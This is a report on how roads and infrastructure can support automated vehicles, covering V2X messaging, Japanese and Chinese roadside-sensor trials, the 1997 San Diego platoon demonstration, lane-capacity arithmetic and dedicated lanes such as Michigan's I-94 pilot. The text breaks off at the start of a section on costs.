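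Attackers could still use false reports of pedestrians to make a fleet brake needlessly and bring a whole street to a halt. V2X systems therefore attach a digital signature to each message, which proves that a registered device sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. But a hacked or faulty device can also sign a false message, so the car has to check whether the message is plausible. If a pedestrian appears to jump 20 metres between two messages, something is wrong with the sensor or the sender.

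### The pedestrian behind the van

A car travelling at speed *v* that reacts after *t* seconds and then brakes at *a* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, this is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 m

If a parked van hides a pedestrian until the car is 15 metres away, the car has 8 metres left for braking and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. To stop within 15 metres, the car must approach the van at no more than 39 km/h.

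With a roadside sensor, the car could stay at 50 km/h if the warning came early enough. The car travels 1.4 metres during each tenth of a second of delay. The Chinese news site 环球网 reports that one supplier, Gosuncn, allows 50 milliseconds to detect an object and 100 milliseconds to decide what to do about it. If those steps happen one after the other, the car would travel 2.1 metres during them alone. The table shows what different delays mean for an adult walking at 1.4 metres per second and a child running at 3.

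| Delay before the car gets the warning | Distance from the pedestrian's path at which the sensor must detect them | How far the adult still is from coming into view | How far the child still is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 m | 0.8 m | 1.7 m |
| 0.15 seconds | 25 m | 1.0 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 30 m | 1.5 m | 3.2 m |
| 1 second | 37 m | 2.2 m | 4.7 m |

So even a fast system has to send its warning while the adult is a metre short of the point where the car's sensors could detect them, when they may be about to step out or stop at the kerb. If the system warns about everybody near the kerb, cars will brake for people who are only waiting, but if it delays the warning until the prediction is reliable, a car doing 50 km/h will get it too late.

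A lost signal is a bigger problem, because a car that receives no message can't tell whether the space behind the van is empty or the transmitter has broken. It may therefore stay at 50 km/h only while it keeps receiving fresh messages that the sensor is working and nobody is there. If the messages stop, it has to slow to 39 km/h, as it would without the equipment. But relying on an "all clear" breaks the cautious rule, because the car is going faster because of a message that could be wrong.

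Taking that risk saves little time on an ordinary street. Slowing gently to 39 km/h for one van and speeding up again adds about 0.7 seconds to a trip. Holding that speed along 500 metres of parked vehicles adds about 11 seconds. A 30 km/h speed limit would remove the problem, since a car at that speed stops in 10 metres. The case for roadside sensors is stronger on faster roads and at large junctions, where a car can't make up for a blocked view just by slowing down a little.

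### Signal timing and roadworks notices

A traffic signal's controller already has data on which lamps are lit, so no sensor has to detect them. It passes this data to a transmitter, which broadcasts it with a small map showing which signal governs each lane. The car finds its lane on the map, looks up the signal for that lane and compares the signal's reported state with its camera image. If the two don't match, the car should prepare to stop.

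The message also gives the earliest and latest times the signal could change. These can be far apart, because many controllers extend a green for approaching traffic or end it after a pedestrian presses a button. A car 100 metres away at 50 km/h will arrive in 7.2 seconds, so if the green will last four to ten more seconds, the car still has to be ready to stop. The data are more useful for confirming the present colour when the sun is behind the lamp, as Ng and Lin wanted, than for predicting whether the light will still be green when the car arrives.

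American agencies share roadwork data in a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx). A crew or contractor records a closure, the agency publishes it in an online feed, and a robotaxi company matches the feed to its map and reroutes its cars. Each entry gives the location, the start and end times and the status of each lane. It can also state whether workers are present and whether anybody has verified the times and positions. Without those details, the company can't tell whether a closure has started or is only planned. If a crew due at 10 p.m. starts at 9:30, a car relying on the schedule will meet cones in a lane its map shows as open.

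Many road authorities still struggle to keep notices up to date. In Japan, staff of the national traffic information centre phone around to find closures that nobody has entered online. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism admits that this leads to late and missing notices and gaps at weekends, and that last-minute cancellations don't always reach drivers. Many municipalities haven't digitised their roadworks records, and participants in a ministry working group doubted that doing so would be worth the cost.

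Since 2023, Austria has used a better method, in which safety trailers and cones fitted with satellite positioning send roadworks warnings to vehicles and transmit where the closure starts. The crew no longer has to remember to send a separate notice, though it still has to put out the right cones.

### Japan's trials

Japan has published some of the clearest measurements of what roadside sensors do for automated vehicles. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, 13 local authorities tested the sensors with automated buses and shuttles, according to *自動運転車とのインフラ連携の取組について*, the transport ministry's (国土交通省) account of the trials. The main comparison concerns right turns at traffic lights in five cities. Japan drives on the left, so a vehicle turning right crosses oncoming traffic.

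Without roadside data, the person on board had to intervene in 63 of 435 runs, or 14.5%. With the data, this fell to 22 of 558, or 3.9%. Most of the drop was in braking interventions, which fell from 28 to 3. In these cases, the bus had typically entered the junction without detecting a distant oncoming vehicle.

The difference is too large to be chance, although people who knew the roadside system was on may have been slower to take over. But a bus that still needs a person in one run out of 25 isn't ready to run without one. The result also depends on how good the bus is. In one of the ministry's examples, better sensors on the bus might have detected an oncoming vehicle that was too far away for the existing ones. In another, a large oncoming vehicle blocked the view, and no sensor on the bus could have detected what was behind it.

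The roadside equipment also introduced new faults. In Shimotsuke, the mounting of a roadside camera sank by a few millimetres, which shifted its view enough to affect detection. Engineers noticed before the trial began and repaired it in about six hours. In Shijonawate, a roadside lidar detected oncoming vehicles correctly, but a software error caused it to signal that the bus could cross when it should have stopped. The people on board had to intervene several times, and the repair took about 19 days. With nobody on board to intervene, these false "all clear" messages would have left the buses worse off than having no roadside system.

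One of the cheapest measures, changing the road markings, cut interventions by 73% at a junction in Kashiwa, the same reduction that roadside sensors achieved for right turns. The road authority moved a stop line back six metres and first narrowed, then erased, a hatched area that made lane changes awkward. Interventions fell from 0.22 per trip to 0.11 and then to 0.06, though other new markings on the same stretch contributed. The two trials dealt with different problems, so this doesn't show that markings can replace sensors, but it does suggest that a city should look at a junction's layout before buying a lidar for it.

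On the Shin-Tomei Expressway, the ministry tested automated lorries, which have trouble joining fast traffic because they accelerate slowly. Roadside sensors measured the position and speed of vehicles on the main carriageway before the lorry's own sensors could detect them, and the lorry timed its acceleration to reach a gap. Of 74 merges with roadside data, 20 succeeded because the lorry had adjusted its timing, and no following vehicle had to change lanes in those 20. Without the data, following vehicles had to change lanes in 4 of 48 merges.

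That comparison is biased in the system's favour, because the ministry had already counted the 20 merges as smooth. Even if the help made no difference, the chance of seeing no lane changes in 20 merges would be about 18%. In roughly seven of the 74, traffic left the lorry less than the safe distance despite the roadside data. The trial shows that the equipment can work and that lorries can use its data, but it is weak evidence that merging became safer.

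The same lorries received notices about the road ahead. When a notice identified the closed lane, the lorry could move over early. Reports of breakdowns and fallen objects gave the position along the road but not the lane, so a lorry couldn't determine which way to move.

### What Japan decided in 2026

On 22 January 2026, Japan's transport ministry set up a headquarters for automated driving, led by the minister. In June it published seven measures, which ministry official Shoichi Takeshita lists in DIGITAL X's *自動運転×道路に関する国土交通省の取り組み【第2回】* (2026). They cover advanced driver assistance, roads, town planning, places with poor public transport, public acceptance, lorries, and other settings such as ports and airports. Under the roads measure, the ministry will write standards for roadside systems and guidelines for street layouts, and test exchanging data between roads and vehicles.

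The standards have to cover both installation and radio bands. A road authority that installs the equipment needs rules for placing and inspecting it, while a bus company that does so needs permission to occupy part of the road. Both need to know which radio band to buy equipment for. A 760 MHz signal bends around obstacles, but the band has little capacity. The 5.8 GHz band works with equipment already in many cars but may suffer interference from the neighbouring band. The 5.9 GHz band has three times the bandwidth of the 760 MHz band but won't be available in Japan until about 2030.

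The lorry measure includes a harder merging trial on about 40 km of the Tohoku Expressway, where the merging lane is around 200 metres long, compared with 500 metres on the Shin-Tomei. The ministry invited applications in July (国土交通省, *東北自動車道における自動運転トラック等の路車協調実証実験 実験車両協力者 公募要領*). Roadside sensors will help automated lorries join the traffic and warn lorries on the main carriageway about vehicles coming down the ramp. Electronic signs will alert human drivers. The work is due to run until March 2028. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that a shorter trial was planned for September to November 2026 to test merging near the Yoyogi entrance to Tokyo's Metropolitan Expressway.

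Japan has several reasons to favour cooperation between vehicles and roads. It is short of drivers, especially for rural buses and long-distance lorries. Its streets are often narrow and shared with pedestrians and cyclists, and some regions get heavy snow. The ministry also describes Japanese society as extremely strict about safety. The government Digital Agency's (デジタル庁) *モビリティ･ロードマップ2026の概要* (2026) adds that Japan has to respond to a technology gap with the United States and China, and that most of Japan's automated services are still trials.

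竹下 explains in *自動運転に関する国土交通省道路局の取り組みについて* that Japan's transport policy treats people, roads and vehicles as one system, and that five government agencies agreed on a shared concept for it in 1999. The country already has some 4,200 roadside units for tolls and traffic data on expressways and national roads. *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota present systems that link cars to the road as a route to deployment.

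Cooperation between vehicles and roads makes most sense for Japan's buses, because an authority can equip the few difficult turns on a route without equipping the rest of the city. *自動運転社会における より安全・円滑な移動の実現* (国土交通省, 2026) sets out the ministry's plans for merging help and advance notices for lorries, junction sensors and better layouts for buses, and mainly roadworks data for robotaxis, which operate across a whole area.

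So Japan's choice is more limited than it sounds. Of the 13 areas the government picked for early commercial services in fiscal 2026, only four are testing roadside sensors with the ministry and one is testing a new street layout. The three areas that use the newest vehicle technology, Yokohama, Kobe and Sakai, have neither. Developers of learned driving models argued in the ministry's working group on robotaxis that roads that are easy for people are also easy for AI, and that AI needs no special equipment as long as there are signs a camera can read.

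The trials also haven't settled whether the equipment is worth having. At an October 2024 panel meeting recorded in 国土交通省's *自動運転の実現に向けたインフラ連携の取組について*, one expert called V2X indispensable and hoped that trials would show it was needed, putting the conclusion before the evidence. Six years after the first trials, the ministry concedes that few systems have gone into full service. Mitsubishi Research Institute's *令和８年度 総務省 地域社会DX推進パッケージ事業 自動運転レベル４検証タイプ* (2026) reports that the technology in a separate communications ministry programme was broadly workable, but that questions about operation and cost remained open.

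### China's vehicle-road-cloud programme

China has installed far more equipment. Its "vehicle-road-cloud" programme links cars to roadside sensors and to city computers that combine the data. By March 2026 it had more than 11,000 roadside units and 20 cities with full coverage, according to *China C-V2X* (2026) by the research firm TechInsights. But only about 4% of vehicles could connect to these units over V2X in 2025. TechInsights expects that share to reach 25% by 2030 if the government makes carmakers fit V2X. An industry alliance had hoped that more than half of new cars would have it by the end of 2026.

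The second stage of Beijing's demonstration zone shows how dense roadside equipment can be, covering 304 junctions in 60 square kilometres, or about five per square kilometre. The zone uses so many kinds of cameras, radars and lidars that the city drew up a standard for maintaining them, according to 北京市经济和信息化局's *车路云一体化路侧智能基础设施 第5部分*. 中国证券报 (2024) reported that officials planned to expand the zone to 600 square kilometres that summer and to 3,000 within two more years.

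In the same article, an executive at Mogo, which builds such systems, complained that cities' roadside equipment was fragmented and had no common design. Other experts said that each city kept its traffic data to itself and that the data were often too inaccurate to use. A car that relies on one city's messages may therefore be unable to use another city's.

Chinese cities tend to measure the programme by activity. 南京市人民政府's *南京市“车路云一体化”建设三年规划* reports 15 test licences, more than 19,000 hours of testing and over 350,000 km of driving. Shanghai has launched a V2X service for ordinary production cars on its expressways, according to 上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范推进工作小组's *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025 年度）* (2026). These measures don't show whether the equipment reduces crashes or lets cars drive themselves on roads where they otherwise couldn't. A city could test this by switching the messages on and off at the same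 junctions, as Japan did, and counting near-misses as well as interventions.

The first Chinese pilots end in 2026, and expectations have become more modest. 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026) expect cities to build such systems in layers, according to local conditions. That would fit the evidence better than equipping every junction, since the equipment can help much more at a blind junction on a bus route than at a quiet one with clear views.

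### Europe and the United States

Most American V2X deployments have been for human drivers. The federal government's pilots in New York, Tampa and Wyoming mainly tested warnings to drivers, much like the Illinois alerts that Chace cited. The pilots can show whether a warning makes a person brake sooner, but a driverless car doesn't get distracted in the same way, so the same warning may not help it.

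In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission reassigned the radio band used by DSRC, the V2X system that Templeton had criticised. It gave more than half of the band to Wi-Fi and the rest to a newer, incompatible V2X technology. Agencies that had bought DSRC equipment had to replace it to keep sending messages to cars. Agencies that send data over the internet, for example through a WZDx feed, avoid this problem because they can change the software without visiting each pole.

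European projects have put more effort into common formats, so that a car can read the same roadworks warning in several countries. Austria's warnings are in daily use, a stage most trials don't reach. Regular use shows that the messages arrive and that cars can interpret them, but not how many crashes they prevent.

### Grading roads by the support they give

A manufacturer can't plan around roadside support unless it knows which roads have it. INFRAMIX, a research project that the European Union funded from 2017 to 2020, proposed five grades as a counterpart to the SAE levels:

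| Grade | What the road provides |
|---|---|
| E | Nothing digital; the car must read the road for itself |
| D | A digital map that includes permanent signs |
| C | Current information in digital form, such as closures, incidents and weather |
| B | Roadside sensors that share what they detect in real time |
| A | Guidance to individual vehicles or groups on speed, gaps and lanes |

China is preparing its own grades for urban roads to make its 20 pilot areas consistent. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in January that a draft was ready for public comment and that ten uses, including signal information and emergency collision avoidance, were already considered suitable for wide application.

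Supporters of such schemes argue that the SAE levels leave out the road's contribution. The level alone doesn't show whether a Level 4 bus drives unaided or stops if a roadside lidar fails. But the manufacturer can list the lidar in the bus's operating domain, and a separate SAE standard, J3216, covers how far vehicles and roads cooperate, from sharing their status to giving instructions.

The grades describe what an authority has installed, not how well it works. Shijonawate's junction would have counted as grade B during the 19 days when its lidar was sending buses wrong information. Reliability matters even more when a route depends on several sites. If each roadside unit works 99% of the time and they fail independently, a bus that needs ten of them will have all ten working on only about 90% of its trips. If each works 99.9% of the time, that rises to 99%. An operator would learn more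 from a published record of each junction's faults, delays and repair times than from a letter grade.

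## Dedicated lanes and separate tracks

Unlike sensors and closure notices, a dedicated lane takes road space from some drivers. Supporters have usually justified this by promising that the lane would carry far more traffic. The United States spent much of the 1990s trying to develop such lanes.

In 1991 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to build a prototype automated highway, with a working road or test track by 1997. The department gave the job to a consortium of nine organisations led by General Motors, which started work in October 1994. Government Technology reported that the aim was to have automated highways in public use by 2020 and to fit up to three times as many cars on existing roads.

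### Eight Buicks in a row

In August 1997 the consortium held demonstrations on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 15 near San Diego, where concrete barriers separated the lanes from other traffic. FHWA, the federal highway agency, counted seven demonstrations with 26 vehicles. The best known was a platoon, a line of cars driving very close together under computer control. California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* describes how the platoon's eight Buick LeSabres worked.

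The cars steered by magnets buried four feet apart along the middle of the lane. Sensors under the bumpers measured the magnetic field, and a computer compared the readings with a stored pattern to work out how far the car was from the centre. Some magnets had their north pole facing up and others their south pole, so a row of them could encode information such as an approaching bend or exit. The cars kept within three inches of the centre, and PATH reported that the system worked equally well in rain and snow, which can hide painted lines from a camera.

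The cars used radar and radio to keep their distance. Radar measured the gap to the car in front, and each car received the speed and acceleration of the car in front and of the leader by radio 50 times a second. With radar alone, each car would have reacted only after the gap ahead had begun to change, and the delays would have added up along the line. Radio let the eighth car brake at almost the same moment as the second. The cars stayed 6.5 metres apart, to within 10 centimetres while cruising.

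PATH argued that driving so close limits the force of a collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) when the front one brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the one behind manages only 5. If they start 6 metres apart, they collide after two seconds, with a speed difference of 6 metres per second. If they start 20 metres apart, they collide with a difference of 11 metres per second. At 34 metres or more, they don't collide at all. Very short gaps and long gaps are therefore both safer than medium ones, at least for the first impact. The consortium's own models showed a similar trade-off, with automated cars driving separately colliding less often than cars in platoons but having more high-speed collisions.

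The demonstration left out the hardest parts of motorway driving. The lanes had no ramps along the way, so the whole platoon started and stopped together, although one car did move into the next lane, drive alone for a mile and rejoin at the back. The driver still had to take over if the steering, throttle or brakes failed, so the system would be Level 3 at best under J3016.

Other vehicles at the same event relied much less on the road. *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration* describes a demonstration, led by Carnegie Mellon University, of cars and buses that carried their own sensors. The consortium also showed cars that used cameras to follow the road, and automated vehicles driving among manually driven ones. Malcolm Dougherty, then director of California's transport department, later told LAist that "we can't put magnets in the pavement everywhere" and that modern cars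 use cameras to follow the lane lines instead.

### Why the programme ended

The Department of Transportation announced in December 1997 that it would stop funding the consortium. It wanted to concentrate on technology that carmakers could sell sooner, such as collision warnings, and the law that paid for the research had just expired. In the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), a review committee agreed with the decision. It thought that seven years was too short to choose a national design, that the consortium couldn't both promote automated highways and judge them objectively, and that making decisions by consensus had made the consortium slow to change course.

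None of these reasons involves a fault in the magnets or the radar. The more basic difficulty was that the consortium's models had suggested roads would carry much more traffic only if automated cars had their own lanes, and many state and local officials doubted that they could pay for such lanes or defend them politically. Carmakers and insurers worried about liability, while environmentalists and planners worried about the effects of extra traffic on emissions and the growth of cities.

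*An Overview of Automated Highway Systems (AHS)* (Cheon, 2003) describes the range of designs that the programme considered, from cars that drove themselves in ordinary traffic without help to computers in the road that controlled every car's throttle, brakes and steering. Giving the road more control makes coordination easier but requires more of the road and more of the cars to change at once. Few people will buy an equipped car before there is a lane for it, and if an authority opens the lane first, hardly any cars will be able to use it.

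### How many cars fit in a lane?

The capacity of a lane depends on how much road each car takes up. Suppose a platoon has *n* cars, each of length *L*, with gaps of *s* between them and a longer gap of *S* before the next platoon. It occupies *nL* + (*n* − 1)*s* + *S* metres. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the number of cars that pass a point each hour is

3600 · *v* · *n* / (*n* · *L* + (*n* − 1) · *s* + *S*)

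With ten 5-metre cars travelling at 30 metres per second, 6 metres apart, and 60 metres between platoons, this is

3600 × 30 × 10 / (50 + 54 + 60) ≈ 6,600 cars an hour

Human drivers manage roughly 2,000, which at the same speed means one car every 54 metres. The length of the platoon makes a great difference:

| Cars in each platoon | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,660 |
| 2 | 2,840 |
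| 5 | 4,950 |
| 10 | 6,590 |
| 20 | 7,880 |

In the first row, automated cars that stay 60 metres apart carry less traffic than human drivers do. Removing the driver doesn't add capacity unless the cars also drive closer together, which is safe only if each one detects almost at once when those ahead are braking. The consortium's models also gave wide ranges, from 2,300 to 11,000 vehicles an hour for platoons in a dedicated lane and from 1,500 to 5,000 for automated vehicles driving separately there, compared with an assumed 2,200 for human drivers. Automated vehicles driving separately in mixed traffic showed little potential for improvement.

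The 60-metre gap allows for differences in braking. If the platoon in front brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the one behind reacts half a second later, the second can still stop in time if it brakes at 4.1 or more. Shortening the gap would increase capacity but leave less room for a car that is heavily loaded or has worn tyres.

Manufacturers might also want longer gaps inside the platoon. PATH's cars could widen their gaps to as much as 15 metres if the radio failed. If ten-car platoons used 15-metre gaps all the time, perhaps because their makers didn't trust other companies' brakes, the lane would carry 4,400 cars an hour. With the same gaps but an average of only four cars per platoon, it would carry about 3,500.

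### Getting in and out

These figures don't account for cars joining or leaving the lane. Neither did the consortium's models, which also left out lorries. PATH applied the same kind of formula to its eight Buicks at 65 mph and got 5,700 cars an hour. Deducting 25% for manoeuvring at entrances and exits left about 4,300, still more than twice what human drivers achieve. The same deduction would reduce the cautious lane, with four-car platoons and 15-metre gaps, to about 2,600, which is a worthwhile 30% improvement on human drivers but far less than the promised tripling.

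The 25% was an allowance that PATH hadn't measured on a road with ramps. Davis (2018), in *Optimal merging from an on-ramp into a high-speed lane*, simulated cars joining a lane of fast platoons. To limit disruption, the joining cars could enter only between platoons. The ramp was too short for them to reach the lane's speed, so they usually joined well below it. Others had to queue at the top of the ramp until a suitable gap approached.

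A car that enters at 20 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared takes five seconds to reach the platoon's speed of 30. In that time, the platoon behind gains 25 metres on it. This uses up nearly half of a 60-metre gap, so a second car usually can't follow it in. A busier lane also has fewer gaps for cars to join.

Leaving a reserved lane can be worse, because the lane is often on the inside of the motorway and a car has to cross the ordinary lanes to reach its exit. If those lanes are full, the car may have to slow down until a gap opens, which also slows the platoon behind it. *Potentials and Implications of Dedicated Highway Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) cites earlier research that found a direct trade-off between lane changes and throughput. It also describes a bottleneck that forms where ineligible drivers have to move out of the reserved lane. If the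 ordinary lanes then back up far enough, eligible cars can't reach the reserved lane.

Separate ramps would avoid much of this, and the consortium expected its dedicated lanes to need them. It estimated that those lanes would cost about as much as carpool lanes, though the cost would vary greatly from site to site. But the review committee found the consortium too optimistic about how similar the problems of automated highways would be to those of ordinary ones.

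### When a reserved lane makes traffic worse

A lane that could carry 4,300 cars is no use if only 600 are able to use it. Suppose a motorway has three lanes in one direction, all full, carrying 6,000 vehicles an hour. An authority reserves one lane, and the other two can carry 4,000 between them. If a share *p* of the vehicles can use the reserved lane, the rest fit into the other two only if

6,000 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 4,000, so *p* ≥ 1/3

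| Share of vehicles able to use the reserved lane | Vehicles in the reserved lane | Vehicles wanting the other two lanes | Vehicles that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 5,400 | 1,400 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 4,800 | 800 |
| 33% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

At 10%, the vehicles that don't fit after one hour would form a queue about 5.6 km long in both ordinary lanes, allowing 8 metres per vehicle. The dedicated lane beside them would be less than a third full.

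On a motorway with two lanes each way, the threshold is a half, and with four it is a quarter. Some eligible drivers will stay out of the lane because their exit is close, so the real threshold is probably higher. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) simulated one reserved lane out of four, which carried more traffic than an ordinary lane once 40% of vehicles could use it. But connected automated cars increased the total flow even when no lane was reserved, so a highway agency could get part of the benefit without reserving one.

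The type of automation matters as much as the number of cars. A literature review in *Evaluation of Dedicated Lanes for Automated vehicles at Roundabouts* (2019) reports that exclusive lanes aren't worthwhile for cars with ordinary adaptive cruise control, which measures the gap ahead but doesn't exchange data with other cars. These cars damp the waves of braking that cause traffic jams, and they help more when spread across all lanes. Dedicated lanes add capacity for cars that coordinate by radio, if enough of them are on the road. Even a driverless car couldn't join a closely spaced platoon without such a radio.

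NACTO estimates that automated vehicles would take at least two decades to reach 90% of traffic, even if every new vehicle were automated. At a steady pace, they would reach a third in about seven years. The threshold doesn't apply when a road has room to spare, as at night, but reserving a lane at those times does nothing to relieve congestion.

### Sharing the lane with buses and carpools

The usual solution is to let other vehicles use the dedicated lane until there are enough automated ones. On the same three-lane motorway, if 10% of vehicles are automated and another 20% are carpools with human drivers, 1,800 vehicles an hour can use the lane. The remaining traffic exceeds the capacity of the other two lanes by 200 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,400 when only automated vehicles can use the dedicated lane.

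Admitting carpools is a good way to fill the lane, but it gives up the reason for having a separate one. A carpool driver can't follow the next car at 6 metres, and a human-driven car between two automated ones breaks up the platoon. The lane goes back to carrying roughly 2,000 vehicles an hour. To get the extra capacity, an authority would later have to remove the carpools, whose drivers would have grown used to the faster lane.

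A dedicated lane is easier to justify for buses than for automated cars. Sixty buses an hour with 40 people in each move 2,400 people, as many as a full lane of 2,000 cars with 1.2 people in each, and they leave most of the lane free. Giving buses priority is useful even if automated cars never become common. Authorities should be more careful about admitting robotaxis to carpool lanes, since an empty robotaxi on its way to collect someone carries fewer people than a car with only a driver.

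### Michigan's I-94

Since the San Diego demonstration, Michigan has come closer than any other American state to giving automated cars their own motorway lane. In August 2020 the Michigan Department of Transportation (MDOT) chose Cavnue, a company that builds digital equipment for roads, to develop about 39 miles of Interstate 94 between Ann Arbor and Detroit. The first users were to be connected buses and shared vans, followed by lorries and private cars, according to MDOT's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project*.

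The department considered four places for the lane, as *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor* explains. MDOT had too little land to add a lane, the inside shoulder was too narrow in places, and using the right-hand lane would have interfered with traffic at every ramp. That left the existing left-hand lane, so the project would have to take capacity from traffic already using it.

The state legislature passed a law allowing MDOT to designate roadways for automated vehicles and charge for their use. Jeff Irwin, a state senator who voted against it, told Current, an Ann Arbor magazine, that he wasn't sure the lane would benefit anyone else and that the bill wasn't clear or controlled.

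Cavnue paid for a pilot on three miles of the westbound carriageway, from Belleville Road to Rawsonville Road. Crews put up flexible posts between the left and middle lanes, and poles in the median with cameras, radar and radio equipment. MDOT reopened the left lane for holiday traffic in December 2023, before the electronics were finished (MDOT, 2023). Cavnue completed the work in May 2024, and the pilot opened in July.

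Testing took place off-peak, and at other times the lane was open to all vehicles except articulated lorries, which had to keep to the two right-hand lanes. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the lane was designed to work with Level 2 cars. According to Axios' *First look* (2024), the equipment at first gave MDOT information about traffic, weather, potholes and obstacles, and messages to vehicles were to follow later.

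The lane on the full corridor would also be open to all vehicles at first, according to MDOT's *Frequently asked questions I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project*. It might be reserved for connected and automated vehicles once their share passed a threshold, which MDOT would set after further traffic and revenue studies. The arithmetic above suggests that on a full three-lane carriageway, the threshold should be at least a third. Drivers would enter and leave through openings at least 2,000 feet long, which gives a car at 65 mph about 21 seconds to find a gap. Buses would travel free, and MDOT left open whether other users would eventually pay.

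For a while the project seemed to be moving ahead. Cavnue (2024) announced in December 2024 that it had agreed outline terms with MDOT to finance and operate the whole corridor. The federal government finished its environmental review on 25 April 2025 (Permitting Dashboard) and found no significant impact. Cavnue (2025) described this as clearance to build all 39 miles under a planned 50-year agreement. In May 2025, TollRoadsNews reported that a Michigan county objected to the project and its user fees.

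MDOT's project page still gives December 2025 as the pilot's "anticipated end", although Cavnue had described a two-year test, which would have lasted until the middle of 2026. Neither appears to have published the results or announced a date for building the rest of the corridor. In its FAQ, MDOT describes itself as "evaluating the opportunity" to build it. Meanwhile, the department has been making conventional repairs to part of the same motorway, where MDOT (2026) announced ramp and lane closures from March until the autumn.

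Cavnue has found other customers. By April 2026, the engineering firm Consor owned the company, and Virginia had hired Cavnue to supply live data on each lane of Interstate 95 around Richmond (Consor Engineers, *Cavnue Awarded Contract to Deliver Next Generation Traffic Operations Data Service*, 2026). The service helps the state's traffic controllers spot incidents and doesn't require a dedicated lane. The Michigan equipment did something similar from the start.

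The pilot provides little evidence about whether a dedicated lane would work, because Michigan never ran one in normal service. It does show how hard it is to close an open lane to most drivers. Every driver on I-94 could benefit from smoother pavement and faster help after a crash, but excluding ordinary cars would have benefited only a few.

### Priority lanes for lorries

Japan avoided the adoption threshold by giving automated lorries priority only at night. In March 2025 it introduced a priority lane for them on about 100 km of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, between the Numazu and Hamamatsu service areas, from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. on weekdays. The road has three lanes each way there, and ordinary traffic needs fewer of them at night. For example, 2,000 vehicles an hour would fit comfortably into two lanes.

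The lane also has a different purpose, which is to ease a shortage of drivers. A lorry that drives itself through the night is valuable even if the lane carries no more traffic than before. Lorries run regular routes between depots, and an operator can schedule them for the hours when the lane is available. Japanese engineers had tried platoons on the same road in 2021, with three lorries about 9 metres apart at 80 km/h and nobody driving the second and third. Most of the saving came from doing without two drivers, since three lorries in a row don't free much road.

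Other vehicles can enter a priority lane, so an automated lorry still has to cope with cars that cut in, breakdowns and roadworks, and it has to merge from the ramps. The lane does make difficult encounters less frequent.

In China, planners earmarked the two inner lanes of the expressway between Beijing and the new city of Xiong'an for automated driving. Setting lanes aside on a new road is easier than taking them from existing traffic, because drivers don't yet depend on them. But China doesn't appear to have closed those lanes to ordinary drivers, and until it does, they provide no more evidence than Michigan's about how an exclusive lane performs.

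### Tracks that keep everyone else out

Driverless vehicles on separate tracks have a much longer record. In Morgantown, West Virginia, small automated cars on rubber tyres have carried passengers along a concrete guideway since 1975. Kobe's Port Liner, a driverless urban railway, opened in 1981. At Heathrow Airport, 21 four-seat pods have run on about 4 km of track between a car park and Terminal 5 since 2011.

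These systems could start decades before robotaxis because a fence removes most of the rare events that make streets difficult. The software doesn't have to predict whether a child will run out or interpret a police officer's gestures. Platform doors can keep people off the track at stations. Morgantown heats its guideway to melt snow, which is practical for a few miles of track but not for a city's streets.

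Control is also simpler on a driverless railway. The signalling system calculates how far each train may safely go, and a train brakes if it stops receiving permission to proceed. The same system holds back the trains behind it, so stopping is nearly always safe. A robotaxi that stopped whenever a message failed to arrive would be a hazard to the traffic behind it, because the robotaxi company doesn't control those vehicles.

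A railway operator owns every train, so it can switch them all to driverless operation, but a motorway agency can't replace its users' cars. Paris converted Line 1 of its metro to driverless operation in 2011 and 2012, running old and new trains together until it had replaced all the old ones.

Dedicated lanes and separate tracks have high capacity only if the vehicles are large. The figures below use typical or assumed loads, except the bus lane figure, which is NACTO's estimate.

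| System | Assumption | People per hour in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Four-seat pods | One full pod every 6 seconds | 2,400 |
| Platoon lane | 4,300 cars with 1.2 people each | 5,200 |
| Bus lane | NACTO's estimate | 8,000 |
| Driverless metro | 600 people every 2 minutes | 18,000 |

Pods at 6-second intervals carry no more people than an ordinary lane of cars. They suit places like Heathrow, where a modest number of people travel between the same few points all day and dislike waiting for a bus. On a crowded city route, a metro makes far better use of an expensive track. A bus lane also carries more people than a lane of platoons, and it needs no automation.

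A barrier also prevents vehicles from leaving the lane. If one car breaks down in a walled-off lane carrying 4,300 cars an hour, about 700 more arrive behind it in the next ten minutes, with no way around. Designers can add a shoulder and regular openings, but a shoulder takes more land and each opening lets in the traffic that the barrier was meant to exclude. Railways need walkways and evacuation plans because trains can get trapped in the same way.

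The main limitation is that the vehicles can't leave the track. A pod can take a passenger from Heathrow's car park to the terminal but not home. The designers of the 1990s intended to avoid this with cars that could leave the track, which their owners would then drive on ordinary streets. But a car that can drive itself on those streets doesn't need a track to be driverless, so the case for building one depends on whether the extra capacity or speed is worth the land.

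## Who pays, how long it takes and who is responsible

Land is only one of the costs of changing a road. Sensors and transmitters cost an authority about the same however many automated vehicles use them, while equipment on a car costs its owner the same wherever the car goes. Roadside equipment therefore pays off only where enough automated vehicles pass. If *C* is the yearly cost of equipping one kilometre, *N* the number of automated vehicles that use it in a year and *b* the benefit to each of them per kilometre, the authority breaks even when

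*N* × *b* = *C*

### A motorway and a quiet street

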